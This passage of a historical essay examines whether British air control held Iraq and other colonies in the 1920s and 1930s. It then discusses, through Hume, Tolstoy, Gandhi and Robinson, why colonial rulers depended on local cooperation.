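| August 1919, whole garrison | 105,000 | 42 | – |
| July 1920, all soldiers | 60,200 | 24 | 26 |
| July 1920, combatants only | 34,200 | 14 | 15 |
| October 1922, combat units | about 12,000 | 5 | 8 |
| March 1924, combat units | about 7,000 | 3 | 6 |

The population figure is uncertain. H. H. Asquith, the former prime minister, told the Commons in 1922 that Iraq and Palestine together had no more than 2.75 million people. Subtracting Churchill's figures for Palestine, which total about 630,000, leaves about 2.1 million for Iraq, which would make all the ratios nearly a fifth higher.

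The number of British and Indian combatants per head of population fell by about four-fifths between 1920 and 1924. With the levies and the Iraqi Army included, it fell by a little more than half. Corum counts 15,000 levies and police in 1922, including the men who formed the core of the Iraqi Army. Including all of them would raise the October 1922 ratio from 8 to 11 per 1,000 people.

Even the lowest figure in the table is high by colonial standards. India had 0.73 soldiers per 1,000 people in 1913, including Indian troops but not police. In 1924 Iraq still had about four times as many British and Indian soldiers per head, as well as nearly 100 aircraft.

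### What Britain saved and who paid

Horne repeats an estimate that the RAF cut British spending in Iraq from about £23 million a year to about £4 million within a year of taking control. The £23 million figure seems to be for the year to March 1922, which ended six months before Salmond took command. Churchill was already expecting to spend only £8 million in the following year.

Much of the saving came from closing down the wartime army's huge support services. In 1920 the army in Iraq was feeding about 60,000 Indian labourers, transport workers and other followers, and another 80,000 people, including prisoners of war and refugees. The Cairo plan cut the number of horses from 47,000 to 17,000, largely by killing them. In 1921 Churchill put the cost of a battalion of Indian infantry at roughly £60,000 to £80,000 a year. But the army of 37 battalions in Iraq and Palestine was going to cost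 £32.5 million that year, or nearly £900,000 per battalion, partly because troops had to be shipped home. Aircraft helped reduce the need for such support because they could reach most of Iraq without a long line of guarded supply posts.

Some of the cost moved from one British department to another. Spending on the air force in Iraq rose from £1.35 million in 1921–22 to £3.58 million in 1923–24, according to Hansard (1926), partly because the air force had taken over services for the soldiers there that the army used to pay for. The army also kept paying for a British battalion after it left Iraq unless the government disbanded it, as Churchill pointed out about the troops in Palestine.

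In June 1920 Churchill told Parliament that India was paying none of the cost of the Indian troops in Iraq, although Corum says that India's budget paid for them and that British taxpayers therefore got them cheaply. In 1921 Britain was also paying to ship Indian soldiers home and demobilise them. Those demobilisations were a real saving, but India's taxpayers resumed paying for the regular battalions that returned to its permanent army.

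Iraq's taxpayers took on a new expense, the Iraqi Army, which depended on Iraqi revenue from the start. Britain paid the levies at first, but Churchill expected the army gradually to absorb the Arab levies. In 1922 this army was far too small to account for more than a fraction of the millions Britain had saved. By 1926 it had six infantry battalions, four cavalry regiments and four artillery batteries, while Britain and India together had three infantry battalions left in the country.

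## Could aircraft hold territory without troops on the ground?

Britain governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate until 1932, and after 1920 it did not have to send another large army to keep the country. The RAF's supporters took this as proof that aircraft could hold a territory. The evidence shows that aircraft could deal with raids and unpaid taxes, but not that they could put down revolts.

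### Quick submissions

In March 1924 William Leach, the junior air minister, read the Commons a line from a despatch by the high commissioner in Iraq, who called the RAF "the main factor in the pacification of the country". According to Hansard, Austen Chamberlain asked whether Leach would publish the whole despatch, but Leach had permission to use only the extract. The extract is weaker evidence than the full despatch would be, because a minister defending the air force chose it.

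Leach also gave two examples. In Aden, a British port and protectorate in southern Arabia, two tribes had been robbing the trade routes inland. The RAF sent two aircraft, and both tribes surrendered the next day. In Palestine and Transjordan (now Jordan), the air force had needed to go on the offensive only once in the preceding year, against a revolt that it ended within 24 hours with armoured cars and one aeroplane.

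Sometimes the threat of bombing was enough. Corum describes how Yemeni tribesmen raided the Aden Protectorate in 1933, drove off livestock and held hostages for ransom. When the British threatened to bomb them, the tribesmen returned the livestock, the remaining hostages and the ransom money.

Some of the reported successes need checking. Newton's *The RAF's Special Force Before the Special Duties Squadrons* describes a bloodless victory at Samawah on the Euphrates. When the Iraqi government summoned 42 sheikhs to a conference and only one came, the RAF stationed aircraft and armoured cars where the main tribes would see them and dropped leaflets. Newton writes that all the sheikhs gave in within a day, without the RAF dropping a bomb. Lord Thomson, the air minister in 1924, gave a different account of what seems to be the same operation, quoted in the BBC's *The 1920s British air bombing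 campaign in Iraq*. He said the chiefs refused to come in, the RAF bombed them for two days in November 1923, and many of them then surrendered. Thomson had no reason to invent two days of bombing, so his version is more likely to be right.

Before aircraft, the army usually sent punitive expeditions to the Indian frontier and the country around Aden rather than occupying them. These columns burned villages and crops, killed anyone who resisted and went home. Thomson argued that the alternative to aircraft was an occupation so complete that nobody would think of resisting, which exaggerates the saving in these places. Corum says an expedition's effect lasted for months or sometimes years. A tribe bombed by the RAF would typically stop raiding, then start again within the next year or so. Aircraft therefore worked about as well as the columns had, but they needed far fewer men and could strike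 much sooner after an offence.

The Colonial Office called the results in Iraq "a conspicuous success", according to Hall's *Ruling the Empire out of the Central Blue*. Omissi concluded that by 1925 air control had clearly maintained British influence in Iraq without the expense of an army garrison, a verdict Vinay Lal quotes in his MERIP review, *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992). This judgement is about influence and money, so aircraft could still have been a poor weapon against people determined to fight.

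### The Kurdish revolts

Such people lived in the mountains of Kurdistan, in northern Iraq. Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish nationalist with his capital at Sulaimaniya, had already rebelled once. Britain exiled him, then let him return on condition that he supported British rule and helped keep the Turks out. He secretly negotiated with the Turks, and by 1923 he and the British were at war.

The RAF bombed Sulaimaniya for several months without noticeably affecting the morale of Mahmud or his supporters. Army and police columns, many of them mounted, also tried to corner his men. The aircraft mainly scouted for the columns and bombed the rebels when the troops had trapped them. By Corum's count, it took three years to drive Mahmud into Iran.

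G. P. MacClellan, an army officer who took part, later listed the aircraft's failures. The rebels camouflaged their camps and moved at night, so pilots often missed them. The RAF consistently exaggerated the casualties it inflicted, and its attempt to supply the columns by air did not work. MacClellan wrote when the army and the RAF were fighting over money, so his criticisms deserve some skepticism.

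British policy in the next revolt supports him, though. In September 1930 an election in Kurdistan turned into a riot, and protesters were soon demanding a united Kurdistan. Mahmud came back in October, and the Iraqi army kept two mounted columns in the field against him until the following May. Aircraft attacked his men only after the columns had found them and pinned them down. After eight years of air control, the British also banned its usual method, bombing villages, because they expected it to win Mahmud support.

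The RAF bombed heavily in the campaign against Sheikh Ahmed of Barzan, a Kurdish leader, between December 1931 and June 1932. But it was working with three battalions, a machine-gun company, an artillery battery and 200 police. Ahmed fled to Turkey after several battles and extensive bombing of his territory, and there is no way to tell how much the battles and the bombing each contributed to his flight.

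Bombing worked better on raiders than on Mahmud partly because the British were asking raiders for less. People give in when they would lose more from the bombing than from meeting the government's demand. Raiders had to hand over stolen livestock and a year's taxes, which were worth less than a village's houses and harvest, while Mahmud's followers would have had to give up the hope of governing themselves. Kurdish tribes also reduced the harm from bombing by posting lookouts who warned of approaching aircraft with smoke signals, and some of the tribes that the RAF bombed most often dug air-raid shelters.

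Corum concludes that air power alone put down none of the serious rebellions in Iraq, but he estimates that a couple of aeroplanes gave an army column as much support as a cavalry battalion. He does not show how he arrived at this estimate. If it is even roughly right, a few airmen and mechanics could replace several hundred horsemen, as long as there was still a column for them to support.

### Accuracy

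To punish a tribe from the air, a pilot had to find the right village and hit it. In November 1928 the RAF dropped 182 bombs on tribesmen on the North-West Frontier of India, and 102 missed the target villages. The Air Staff cited operations there that month as proof that its crews could destroy a chief's house and leave the rest of his village unharmed. Corum accepts that carefully chosen crews flying low did this a few times, but calls the general claim ludicrous. Many of the squadrons flew Bristol Fighters, which had no bombsights. In the frontier campaign of March 1932, half the bombs fell inside the target villages, only slightly more than the 44 percent in 1928.

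Finding the right village could be as hard as hitting it. From 7,000 feet one valley in Kurdistan looked much like the next, and crews sometimes bombed friendly villages by mistake. Nobody can say how often, because the RAF did not publicize its errors and the victims could not complain to Parliament. Satia (2014) writes in *Drones* that it was not unusual for aircraft in Iraq to bomb the wrong town, and that pilots sometimes failed to notice whole sections of a Bedouin tribe on the move. Arnold Wilson, the former head of the civil administration, dismissed complaints about such errors, arguing that mirages kept people on the ground from judging the pilots fairly.

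The Air Ministry argued that aircraft could hold territory and that their accuracy hardly mattered. One official explained that the scheme worked by terror, because everyone in a village would believe the man in the aeroplane was looking at them personally, and nobody could tell a reconnaissance flight from a raid. In Transjordan, the RAF flew over the camps of disobedient tribes at night because it thought this made a particularly strong impression.

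The theory has a gap. Suppose that a raid costs a village D, and that the village expects a raid with probability *p* if it defies the government and *q* if it obeys. Obeying then saves it

(p − q) × D

on average, and it has a reason to obey only if this is more than the cost of doing what the government wants. Terror makes D larger. Every bomb on a friendly village raises *q*, and if *q* gets close to *p*, obedience brings no safety however frightening the aircraft are. Air control therefore needed someone who could tell the obedient from the defiant.

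### Intelligence

In Iraq, gathering local intelligence was mainly the job of RAF officers in the districts, called Special Service Officers. Ralph Cochrane, an airman writing about Aden in 1931, called accurate and detailed knowledge of the people "the essence of air control", and thought that only constant contact with them could provide it. In 1930, when the RAF planned to extend the scheme in Somaliland, its chief listed the two most important requirements as reliable intelligence officers of this kind and air officers who knew the country, its villages and its grazing grounds.

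Newton describes the RAF's trouble finding officers for lonely posts on the edge of the desert. Few pilots wanted them, so the air force offered extra marks in the Staff College examination and allowances for a horse, a groom and an interpreter. It also recruited soldiers who already knew the region, because it could teach a soldier to use aircraft faster than it could teach an airman Arabic and tribal politics. H. P. W. Hutson, a junior army officer, took the job at Fallujah partly because the RAF would pay him another £20 a month for learning Arabic.

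John Glubb's account of one of his first assignments shows what an officer could learn by visiting villages in person. The RAF sent him to tell a group of villages between Baghdad and Basra to pay their taxes or be bombed. The area's British official thought it too dangerous to leave town, and the sheikhs would not come to town because they were afraid of prison. Glubb rode out and stayed with them for two days. They told him that farmers upstream had taken all the water, so their crops had died and they had nothing to sell. He admitted that he had come to map their houses for the bombers and advised them to report to the official, but they refused.

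The next day Glubb guided the aircraft in. The villagers scattered, and the RAF bombed the sheikhs' houses and dispersed the flocks. The sheikhs then came to town, where Glubb had arranged for the Iraqi interior minister to meet them. They agreed on a scheme to regulate the water, which let the villages pay their taxes. Glubb told this story in an interview more than fifty years later, and it reflects well on him. But even in his account, the bombing only brought the sheikhs to a meeting. The government had failed to manage the water and had not known that this was why the taxes went unpaid.

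The RAF also relied on the people it meant to bomb. Custom required the sheikhs to welcome a guest, so they fed Glubb and explained their affairs to him. He noted with some amusement that they did this even when their guest told them he was mapping their villages for an attack. Satia adds that the officers had to judge when a tribe was ready to submit, so that the RAF would stop bombing it.

Writers disagree about how much the officers knew. Newton argues that air control worked more because of them than because of the aircraft. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he found in his later book that bombing alone was more likely to provoke resistance than to end it. He may be generous to the officers, because he is a retired special-operations airman and sees them as early special forces. Satia thinks many of them distrusted facts and relied on what they took to be an intuitive grasp of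 the Arab mind. She points out that the RAF counted on them to "sense impending events", if not to uncover the facts. The bombing of the wrong towns seems to support her, although some of those mistakes must have been the pilots' own.

### Collective punishment and its critics

Even when the RAF bombed the right village, it punished everyone there for what a few had done. The war secretary thought this would ruin the policy. He doubted that fathers and husbands in Iraq would accept British rule once they realised it rested on "our intention of bombing women and children". Sir George Milne, the head of the army in the late 1920s, complained that constantly bombing the tribes around Aden would never create the conditions for peaceful administration. In India, the viceroy and other senior officials also disliked the idea, partly because they expected it to make the frontier tribes hate the British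 more.

Some of these critics had a stake in the argument, because the army wanted the RAF's job. The army had also burned crops and food stores and shelled villages on its own expeditions, which makes its claim to be shocked less convincing. But the critics could still be right that bombing would make enemies, and the British acted on that prediction in Kurdistan in 1930.

The RAF replied that its method was humane because it warned people before bombing, so most of the damage was to property. The Air Ministry also argued that all war is indiscriminate, and compared bombing with naval blockades and shelling, which also killed civilians. In its view, bombing kept the attackers safer and saved enemy lives by making the enemy give up sooner. Satia points out that blockades were wartime measures, while air control was supposed to be a way of policing in peacetime.

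The promise to warn people was unreliable. The RAF's headquarters in India accepted it reluctantly in 1923, while arguing that heavy casualties had the greatest effect on morale. Later in the decade, its aircraft often bombed frontier tribes without warning. Corum quotes a flight commander who served there in the 1930s. His squadron would warn a tribe that any assembly, normally defined as ten people, would be bombed. He once found nine, decided that was close enough, and "blew them up". Satia writes that a hundred casualties in a single operation were not unusual.

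Britain also argued that Pathan (Pashtun) society on the frontier recognised only collective responsibility. This might justify fining a whole tribe for a raid, since its members could share the cost. It is a much worse argument for killing people who had no power to stop the raiders, such as small children. In 1932 the high commissioner in Iraq defended the bombers by saying that "civilian population" meant something different there, because the tribes were heavily armed and every man was a potential fighter. That argument did not cover women and children either, and British officials tended to justify their deaths by asserting that sheikhs did not much mind them.

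In 1921 the Air Staff privately considered whether to adopt rules that nominally confined bombing to military targets "to preserve appearances", although it believed that air warfare had made such limits "obsolete and impossible". Officials argued repeatedly about the morality of bombing, although the BBC's article reports that there was apparently little debate about it. Some MPs kept asking where and why the RAF had bombed and whether it had killed inhabitants. But the government censored press reports from Iraq and restricted travel there, so the public had little information.

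Satia argues that saving money cannot explain why Britain chose Iraq for air control, since every colony cost money. She thinks officials found bombing acceptable there because they imagined a featureless desert full of people who loved fighting and accepted death as fate. Trenchard told Parliament in 1930 that the members of many tribes had "no objection to being killed". Lal mentions that some people proposed using air control against the Irish and against strikers in Britain but that the government never did, which also fits Satia's argument.

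But geography could explain part of the pattern. The publisher's description of Omissi's book, *Air power and colonial control* (1990), places the most effective air policing in a crescent from north-eastern Africa through south-western Arabia to the North-West Frontier. Much of this is dry, open country where columns moved slowly and villages were easy to see from the air. Iraq had also been exceptionally expensive, so a cheaper garrison was worth more there than in most colonies.

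### The French in Syria and Morocco

Like Britain, France hoped at first that aircraft could replace troops, though it was more realistic about how far they could. It occupied Syria and Lebanon in 1919 and had four squadrons there by the end of the year. General Maxime Weygand, who commanded the garrison, called air power "indispensable" and asked for more squadrons so that he could send soldiers home. In 1924 he told his airmen to bomb tribal groups when incidents occurred, much as the RAF did in Iraq.

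The following year the Druze, a religious minority with a stronghold in southern Syria, began a revolt that lasted until 1927. Corum puts the number of rebels at 40,000. France sent 30,000 troops and more aircraft, and fought several large battles. An army with air support attacked the Druze stronghold of Soueida, though French airmen claimed a decisive part in the assault, where they helped to pin down and destroy a large rebel force.

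France used aircraft in Morocco on a far larger scale than Britain ever did in Iraq. In 1923 it sent 36 battalions and six squadrons as reinforcements, and its airmen dropped 345 tons of bombs. By 1925 it had ten squadrons there. That year Abd el-Krim, whose Rif tribes had destroyed a Spanish army in 1921 and taken its artillery, invaded the French zone and pushed the defenders out of the highlands. In July the ten squadrons flew 1,759 combat sorties, nearly six a day per squadron. They helped slow the advance but could not stop it without the infantry.

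French aircraft mainly supported troops on the ground rather than replacing them. They dropped supplies to isolated posts in the Rif, which let small garrisons hold out for long periods. The British had failed to do anything similar in Kurdistan. France also converted 22 aircraft into ambulances and set up collection points at forward airfields, and in 1925 it flew 987 sick and wounded men to hospitals in the rear.

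Omissi notes that the French had a reputation for ruthlessness and were less likely than the RAF to warn a village before bombing it. Corum partly excuses them because they were often fighting what amounted to a conventional war, and he found no evidence that they bombed people over taxes. The comparison also favours Britain unfairly because, after air control began, the RAF in Iraq never faced a rising as large as the Druze revolt. When Britain faced one there in 1920, it needed about 90,000 soldiers, including non-combatants.

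### East Africa and Palestine

At first the RAF claimed less for aircraft than its admirers later did. In 1922 an RAF officer wrote that he was not suggesting aircraft alone could garrison a country. By 1929 Trenchard was confident enough to propose that the air force take over the defence of Kenya, Uganda, Tanganyika and Nyasaland, with aircraft replacing six battalions of the King's African Rifles. Such plans rested on the Air Staff's belief that aircraft could police the remoter parts of the empire more cheaply and effectively than the army (Killingray 2009, *'A Swift Agent of Government'*).

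The army opposed the plan, as it opposed Trenchard's bid for the North-West Frontier. It stood to lose six battalions and the command of four territories to a service it had long wanted to abolish. Its generals insisted that aircraft were useful only as part of the older services, but they had been badly wrong about Somaliland. The General Staff had predicted that the army would have to rescue the aeroplanes there, and the War Office had estimated that another expedition would take two or three divisions and several million pounds. The 1920 campaign cost a small fraction of that sum.

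There was reason to doubt that aircraft would save as much money in East Africa as they had in Iraq, where they helped to replace an expensive wartime army. In 1930 Kenya, Uganda and Nyasaland had fewer than 3,000 soldiers between them, nearly all locally recruited and paid far less than Europeans. Those soldiers could also guard a district office or search a village, which an aeroplane could not do.

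In Palestine, the army did not let the RAF try to hold territory without ground troops. Leach told the Commons in 1924 that a single squadron had let Britain reduce its ground forces there, and by then they were down to a cavalry regiment and some armoured cars. The Arab revolt began in 1936 with about 5,000 insurgents and grew to 15,000 by 1938. Britain had to rush in thousands of soldiers. In 1938, the fighting killed 1,138 rebels, 486 Arab civilians, 292 Jews and 69 Britons.

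Arthur Harris, who commanded the RAF in Palestine and later led the bombing of Germany, wanted to drop one large bomb on "each village that speaks out of turn". The army refused and used aircraft mainly to support its own operations, such as flying cover for road convoys at risk of ambush. *Military Lessons of the Arab Rebellion in Palestine 1936* (1938), an official report, describes how the army divided the country into aircraft zones and assigned flights of bombers to each.

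Corum thinks the army was right. Much of the fighting in Palestine took place in towns, where bombs would have hit people on every side. The RAF's bombing was inaccurate enough to make mistakes likely. Palestine also had good communications with the outside world, so a mistake that nobody would have heard about in Kurdistan would have caused an international scandal there. Corum attributes the end of the revolt to a political settlement that limited Jewish immigration. This probably gives the troops too little credit, but under either explanation the bombers contributed little.

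### What else kept Iraq quiet?

Aircraft were only one of several changes in Iraq after 1920. King Faisal's government could offer posts to the former Ottoman officers who had helped lead the revolt, and settle disputes that British officials had not understood, like the one over water. Its new army supplied the columns that fought Mahmud in 1930–31.

Relations with Turkey improved as well. The peace treaty of 1923 left the future of Mosul open, and Turkey accepted its loss only in 1926. The political scientist Robert Pape credits the RAF with making the Turks pull back from the border in October 1924, after it moved squadrons north and carried out a few raids. But the Turks faced soldiers as well as aircraft. Corum objects that six battalions and two artillery batteries also went north. Britain and India had only four battalions in Iraq by March 1924, so his six must have included levies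 or Iraqi troops, unless he is counting battalions from the operations of 1923, when the garrison was larger.

The king, the squadrons and the first Iraqi troops all arrived within about two years, so timing does not help to separate these causes. Geography helps a little, because the RAF flew over the whole country but the three major revolts that Corum describes after 1920 were all in Kurdistan. In the Arab south, the centre of the 1920 revolt, trouble stayed small enough for aircraft, armoured cars and police to handle. The obvious political difference is that many Kurds did not want to live under an Arab government in Baghdad. This suggests that aircraft kept order where people could tolerate the government and failed where a large group rejected it. The evidence is not conclusive, since Kurdistan was also mountainous and for several years had Turkish forces across the border.

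Iraq's own rulers evidently thought aircraft were worth having. According to *Air Control Over the Tribes*, the Iraqi defence ministry issued a secret manual on using them in 1935, three years after independence, for air force officers and the civilian officials working with them. It covered nomads and people in scattered villages, whom the government struggled to reach by any other means.

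## Why did rulers with better weapons still depend on local cooperation?

The British had nearly 100 aircraft in Iraq, but they still needed sheikhs who would talk to a visiting officer, levies to hold the outposts and clerks to record who had paid. In 1741, when soldiers still carried muskets, the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why every government needs such help.

### Hume on force and opinion

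In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found nothing in human affairs more surprising than how easily a few people govern many. He argued that the governed are always the stronger side, so rulers have only opinion to support them, in military despotisms as much as in free governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

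Hume used "opinion" to mean the beliefs that a government is useful and about as good as any that could easily replace it, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He treated fear and the hope of reward as secondary. One man can hurt only the few people within his reach, so a tyrant is frightening only if others will carry out his orders, or if everybody thinks they will. People can therefore keep obeying a ruler whom hardly anyone respects, as long as each expects the rest to obey.

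The Maxim gun makes Hume's premise that the governed are always stronger less obvious. At Omdurman, each of Kitchener's soldiers disabled 80 to 100 times as many enemies as each of the Khalifa's did. But in 1913 India had 315 million people and only 76,244 British combatants. If one Indian in ten had taken up arms, they would have outnumbered the British by more than 400 to one. Even if every Indian soldier had sided with the British, the odds would have been about 137 to one, more than the Omdurman advantage could offset under either of Lanchester's laws. No rebel army of that size could have gathered or fed itself, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Hume's premise still held for India, provided that Indians acted together.

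Under Hume's argument, a despot needs only his soldiers' good opinion, so a government in London or Paris could fill a colony with soldiers from home and ignore what its subjects thought. France came closest to this in Algeria. Elsewhere European soldiers were too scarce and expensive, so rulers depended mostly on the good opinion of Indian, Indonesian and African soldiers.

### Tolstoy and Gandhi on India

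In December 1908 the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote *A Letter to a Hindu* in reply to the editor of *Free Hindustan*, a nationalist periodical, who believed that Britain held India because Indians had not met force with force. Tolstoy argued that Indians had instead enslaved themselves by accepting force as the basis of society and fighting one another on behalf of their rajahs. Otherwise, he reasoned, a trading company with 30,000 ordinary men could not have subdued 200 million people. He advised Indians to take no part in the administration, the courts, tax collection or, above all, the army.

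Tolstoy's figures suit the East India Company's time better than his own. By 1908 India had about 300 million people and 76,000 British soldiers. He also left out the 150,000 Indian soldiers serving beside them, who would have strengthened his case. Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer and campaigner in South Africa, admitted in his November 1909 introduction to the letter that some of its facts were wrong but called its logic unassailable.

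In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Gandhi's dialogue between an editor and an impatient reader, the editor says, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." Indian princes had asked the East India Company for help against one another, Indian merchants had welcomed its silver, and quarrels between Hindus and Muslims had given it openings. Gandhi thought the same causes kept the British in India, and that the sword was "entirely useless" for holding it. Rothermund, in *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*, finds in the dialogue the reasons for Gandhi's later campaign of non-cooperation.

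Both men wrote as if Indians had made a single collective choice, but Etemad dates Indian nationalism only to the 1880s and 1890s. A soldier from Madras who fought for the Company against the kingdom of Mysore in 1790 had no reason to think of India as his, so he was not giving it away. The Company still needed him, however, and had to pay him.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In a 1972 essay, the historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire on this dependence. Most earlier theories had explained empires by what European ministers, traders or investors wanted. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, summarises Robinson's argument that local collaborators helped to create empires, then to preserve them and finally to dissolve them.

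In Robinson's account, the colonial government struck a bargain with a local elite, which had to keep its own followers content. A chief who delivered taxes and labour expected something in return, such as trade, weapons or support against a rival. If the government demanded too much and gave too little, the chief lost his followers and was no longer useful as a collaborator. The government then had to reduce its demands, find another chief or send in its own troops.

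Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, is an early example. Its ruler, the Nizam, treated the first British diplomats at his court, around 1779, as possible clients. The diplomats had to follow Indo-Persian forms of diplomacy, and he would cooperate only if the British supplied troops to fight his Indian enemies.

Bührer and colleagues concede that Robinson's thesis may have been something of a truism, though most earlier historians had ignored it. They fault him for concentrating on elites and for dividing people too neatly into colonisers and colonised. They prefer the word "cooperation" to "collaboration", which German and French readers associate with helping the Nazis, but they warn that the milder word can disguise exploitation.

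The theory can be tested because it predicts that rulers who relied heavily on local authorities would find it hard to overrule them. British Africa offers some support. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, reports that once officials had accepted custom as a source of authority, it bound them too. Their attempts to give individuals the right to buy and sell land mostly failed. In the 1930s, chiefs in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, organised farmers to withhold their cocoa from European buyers.

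### What weapons could not supply

Rulers needed soldiers to use their weapons, and European soldiers were expensive. Etemad puts the cost of a Senegalese rifleman on the eve of the First World War at 500 francs, against 1,137 for a soldier in France. In the 1870s the African soldier had been only about a quarter cheaper. At the prewar rates, replacing the 12,500 locally recruited soldiers in French West Africa with Frenchmen would have cost another 8 million francs, not counting the extra expense of keeping Europeans in the tropics and replacing those who died. Both prewar costs come from the rough transcript of Etemad's lectures, but they would have to be badly wrong for the European soldier to have been cheaper.

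As the East India Company took territory in India, it gained the right to tax the land, and it used the revenue to recruit more soldiers, who took more territory.

Officials who did not speak the language got most of their information through interpreters, clerks and local notables. Bührer and colleagues write that colonisers learned about local politics, economies and revenue systems through these intermediaries. They cite the historian Jürgen Osterhammel, who finds it completely implausible that so few Europeans could have expanded so far in ignorance of the societies they entered. They also count the loss of such contacts among the main causes of decolonisation. In the late nineteenth century, colonial governments replaced chiefs with bureaucracies and gradually lost touch with their subjects. Air control in Iraq also depended on local informers, who told pilots which village to bomb.

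Collecting taxes required more people than any colonial government could send from Europe. Richens counts barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies in the late 1930s, or one for every 30,000 people. With five people to a household, each administrator would have had 6,000 households to assess. Visiting them all in a working year of 300 days would have meant twenty visits a day, with no time for other duties.

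Governments therefore used people who already had power over the taxpayers. In parts of India, the British collected land revenue through large landlords. In the Zambezi valley of Mozambique, Alexopoulou and Frankema describe landholders called *prazeiros*, mostly of mixed descent, who had for centuries used private armies of slaves to protect their property and collect taxes. They had received their land titles from the Portuguese crown, but they resisted when Portugal tried to take direct control, and Portugal overcame them in the 1890s only with British support. Chiefs elsewhere were less dangerous, but they could underpay their taxes by under-reporting their populations.

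Rulers could take labour by force more easily than any other service. Armies needed carriers, and governments needed men to build roads and railways. Etemad points out that Europeans were far too expensive for such work in the tropics, so every colonial power used local workers, many of them forced. Soldiers could guard a road gang, but someone still had to find the men, and forced labour could provoke a revolt. In 1902 the Ovimbundu of central Angola rose against oppressive labour conditions and Portuguese interference in the rubber trade.

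Courts also depended on local cooperation. Troops could burn the village of a man who defied the government, but two families disputing a field needed a judgment that both would accept. Gandhi, himself a lawyer, thought the courts were central to British power, because people who settled their own quarrels would not have needed a third party to rule them. *Gandhi on the Theory of Voluntary Servitude* (Sharp, 1962) reprints a passage in which he argued that English judges, lawyers and police on their own could have ruled only the English. He concluded that Indian lawyers had done the country grave harm by making the courts work.

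In most of tropical Africa, chiefs heard ordinary cases under customary law, passed on orders and kept the peace from day to day. Under this system, called indirect rule, a few European officials governed by supervising existing or appointed local authorities. Lugard, who had commanded the West African Frontier Force, made it a doctrine in Northern Nigeria, while the French officially preferred to govern more directly. Richens argues that the shortage of administrators forced every power to rule this way, whatever its doctrine.

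Where there were no chiefs, officials appointed some, but they could not choose just anybody. In 1935 J. S. Fenton wrote a report for the government of Sierra Leone on how Nigeria handled this. Officers there had to trace a people's history, find out what remained of its institutions, and use them to set up an executive and courts that "the people will accept and obey now". They were not to reject a sound arrangement that people wanted just because it departed from ancient custom. A government that could have relied on force alone would have had little reason to do all this.

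This system turned some opposition away from the Europeans. An official in the Gold Coast reported in 1930 that any disturbances were always "faction fights". Rivals for a chieftaincy had to persuade officials that tradition supported their claims, and another official complained that people had turned manufacturing traditions into a rural industry.

### Why people cooperated

Many soldiers served for the money. Etemad describes the East India Company's pay as relatively high and, more unusually, regular. African soldiers earned less and made up for it with loot and captured women, whom the army distributed as wives, so a large part of the burden of their service fell on other Africans.

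Government service also gave men status. Etemad suggests that the army could seem less unjust than the rest of colonial society. The government's backing gave a village headman power over his neighbours. Gandhi wrote in 1930 that the British had created a class of subordinates, from the headmen down to their assistants, who cringed before their foreign masters and terrorised everybody else.

Some people cooperated with colonial powers because they wanted an ally. The kingdom of Buganda, in what is now Uganda, used its ties with the British to strengthen its position as a regional power, and its rulers could reasonably have thought that the British were working for them.

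Others cooperated despite a low opinion of British rule. Ghulam Husain Khan was an experienced official whose family had served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s, when the Mughal state was collapsing and the Company was hiring. Yet he described how the Company's corrupt officials were draining Bengal of its wealth, and he was convinced that they would never understand Indian customs or principles of government. Bührer and colleagues call such men "uneasy collaborators", a phrase from the historian Christopher Bayly.

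Rulers also chose carefully whom to recruit. British officers in India held that certain "martial races" made better soldiers by birth. After the rebellion of 1857–58, they increasingly favoured Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims, Gurkhas and Pathans over the high-caste Hindus of the Ganges plain, who had filled the Bengal army. Politics shaped this theory at least as much as observation did, since the high-caste regiments had rebelled and troops from Punjab had helped defeat them. In Africa, according to Etemad, Europeans also preferred supposed warrior peoples and Christian converts. They enlisted followers of African religions to contain Muslims, herders to control farmers and, in Madagascar, people from the coast to offset those from the highlands.

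Scholars disagree about how far colonial rulers created the divisions they used. Etemad thinks the colonisers worsened divisions that already existed. Ilia Xypolia, a political scientist, argues that the British deliberately set up a structure of divide and rule to gain from existing or emerging hostilities between communities. The two views differ mainly in emphasis. In Kenya before colonial rule, for example, many Maasai herders had left herding and taken refuge among neighbouring farmers and hunters. Richens reports that colonial boundaries then separated peoples who had mixed fairly freely.

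Many of those who cooperated with colonial governments had little choice. Some of France's first African soldiers were slaves whose masters had sold them to the army, and others were prisoners of war. In Angola and Mozambique, the governor set a quota of recruits for each province. The Portuguese paid loyal chiefs to round up the men, who had made no such bargain themselves.

Even people who got nothing from foreign rule might pay its taxes, because it was dangerous to refuse unless many others did the same. Suppose that a ruler's troops can punish K villages a year. Punishment costs a village D, and obedience costs it T in taxes and labour. If *m* villages refuse, where *m* is larger than K, and the troops pick their targets at random, each village that refuses can expect to lose

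(K / *m*) × D

Refusal is cheaper than obedience only if this is less than T, which means that

*m* > K × D / T

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 villages, troops can punish 20 villages a year, and each punishment costs a village as much as ten years' taxes. A village gains by refusing to pay taxes only if more than 200 villages refuse. The same villages, with the same low opinion of the government, may therefore all pay or all refuse, depending on what each expects the others to do.

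In this example, troops who can reach only 2 percent of the villages can hold all of them. Good informers strengthen the ruler's position, because if he knows which villages refused first and always punishes those first, no village wants to be among the first twenty to refuse.

### Cooperation under threat

People who pay to save their houses have not consented in the ordinary sense. In statements collected by Sharp, Gandhi said that a despot often obtains consent by force and that no government can last without the people's cooperation, "willing or forced". Bührer and colleagues see coercion and cooperation as closely linked, since the colonial state usually turned to violence when cooperation failed. They also distrust local leaders' declarations of consent, which officials wanted to show to rival powers and their own governments and frequently obtained by threats.

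This objection defeats Tolstoy's claim that Indians had enslaved themselves. In the example, a village that pays is making its best available choice, and no single village can change the outcome by being braver. The objection weakens the claim that rulers depended on cooperation much less, because a government needs the tax whether people pay willingly or out of fear.

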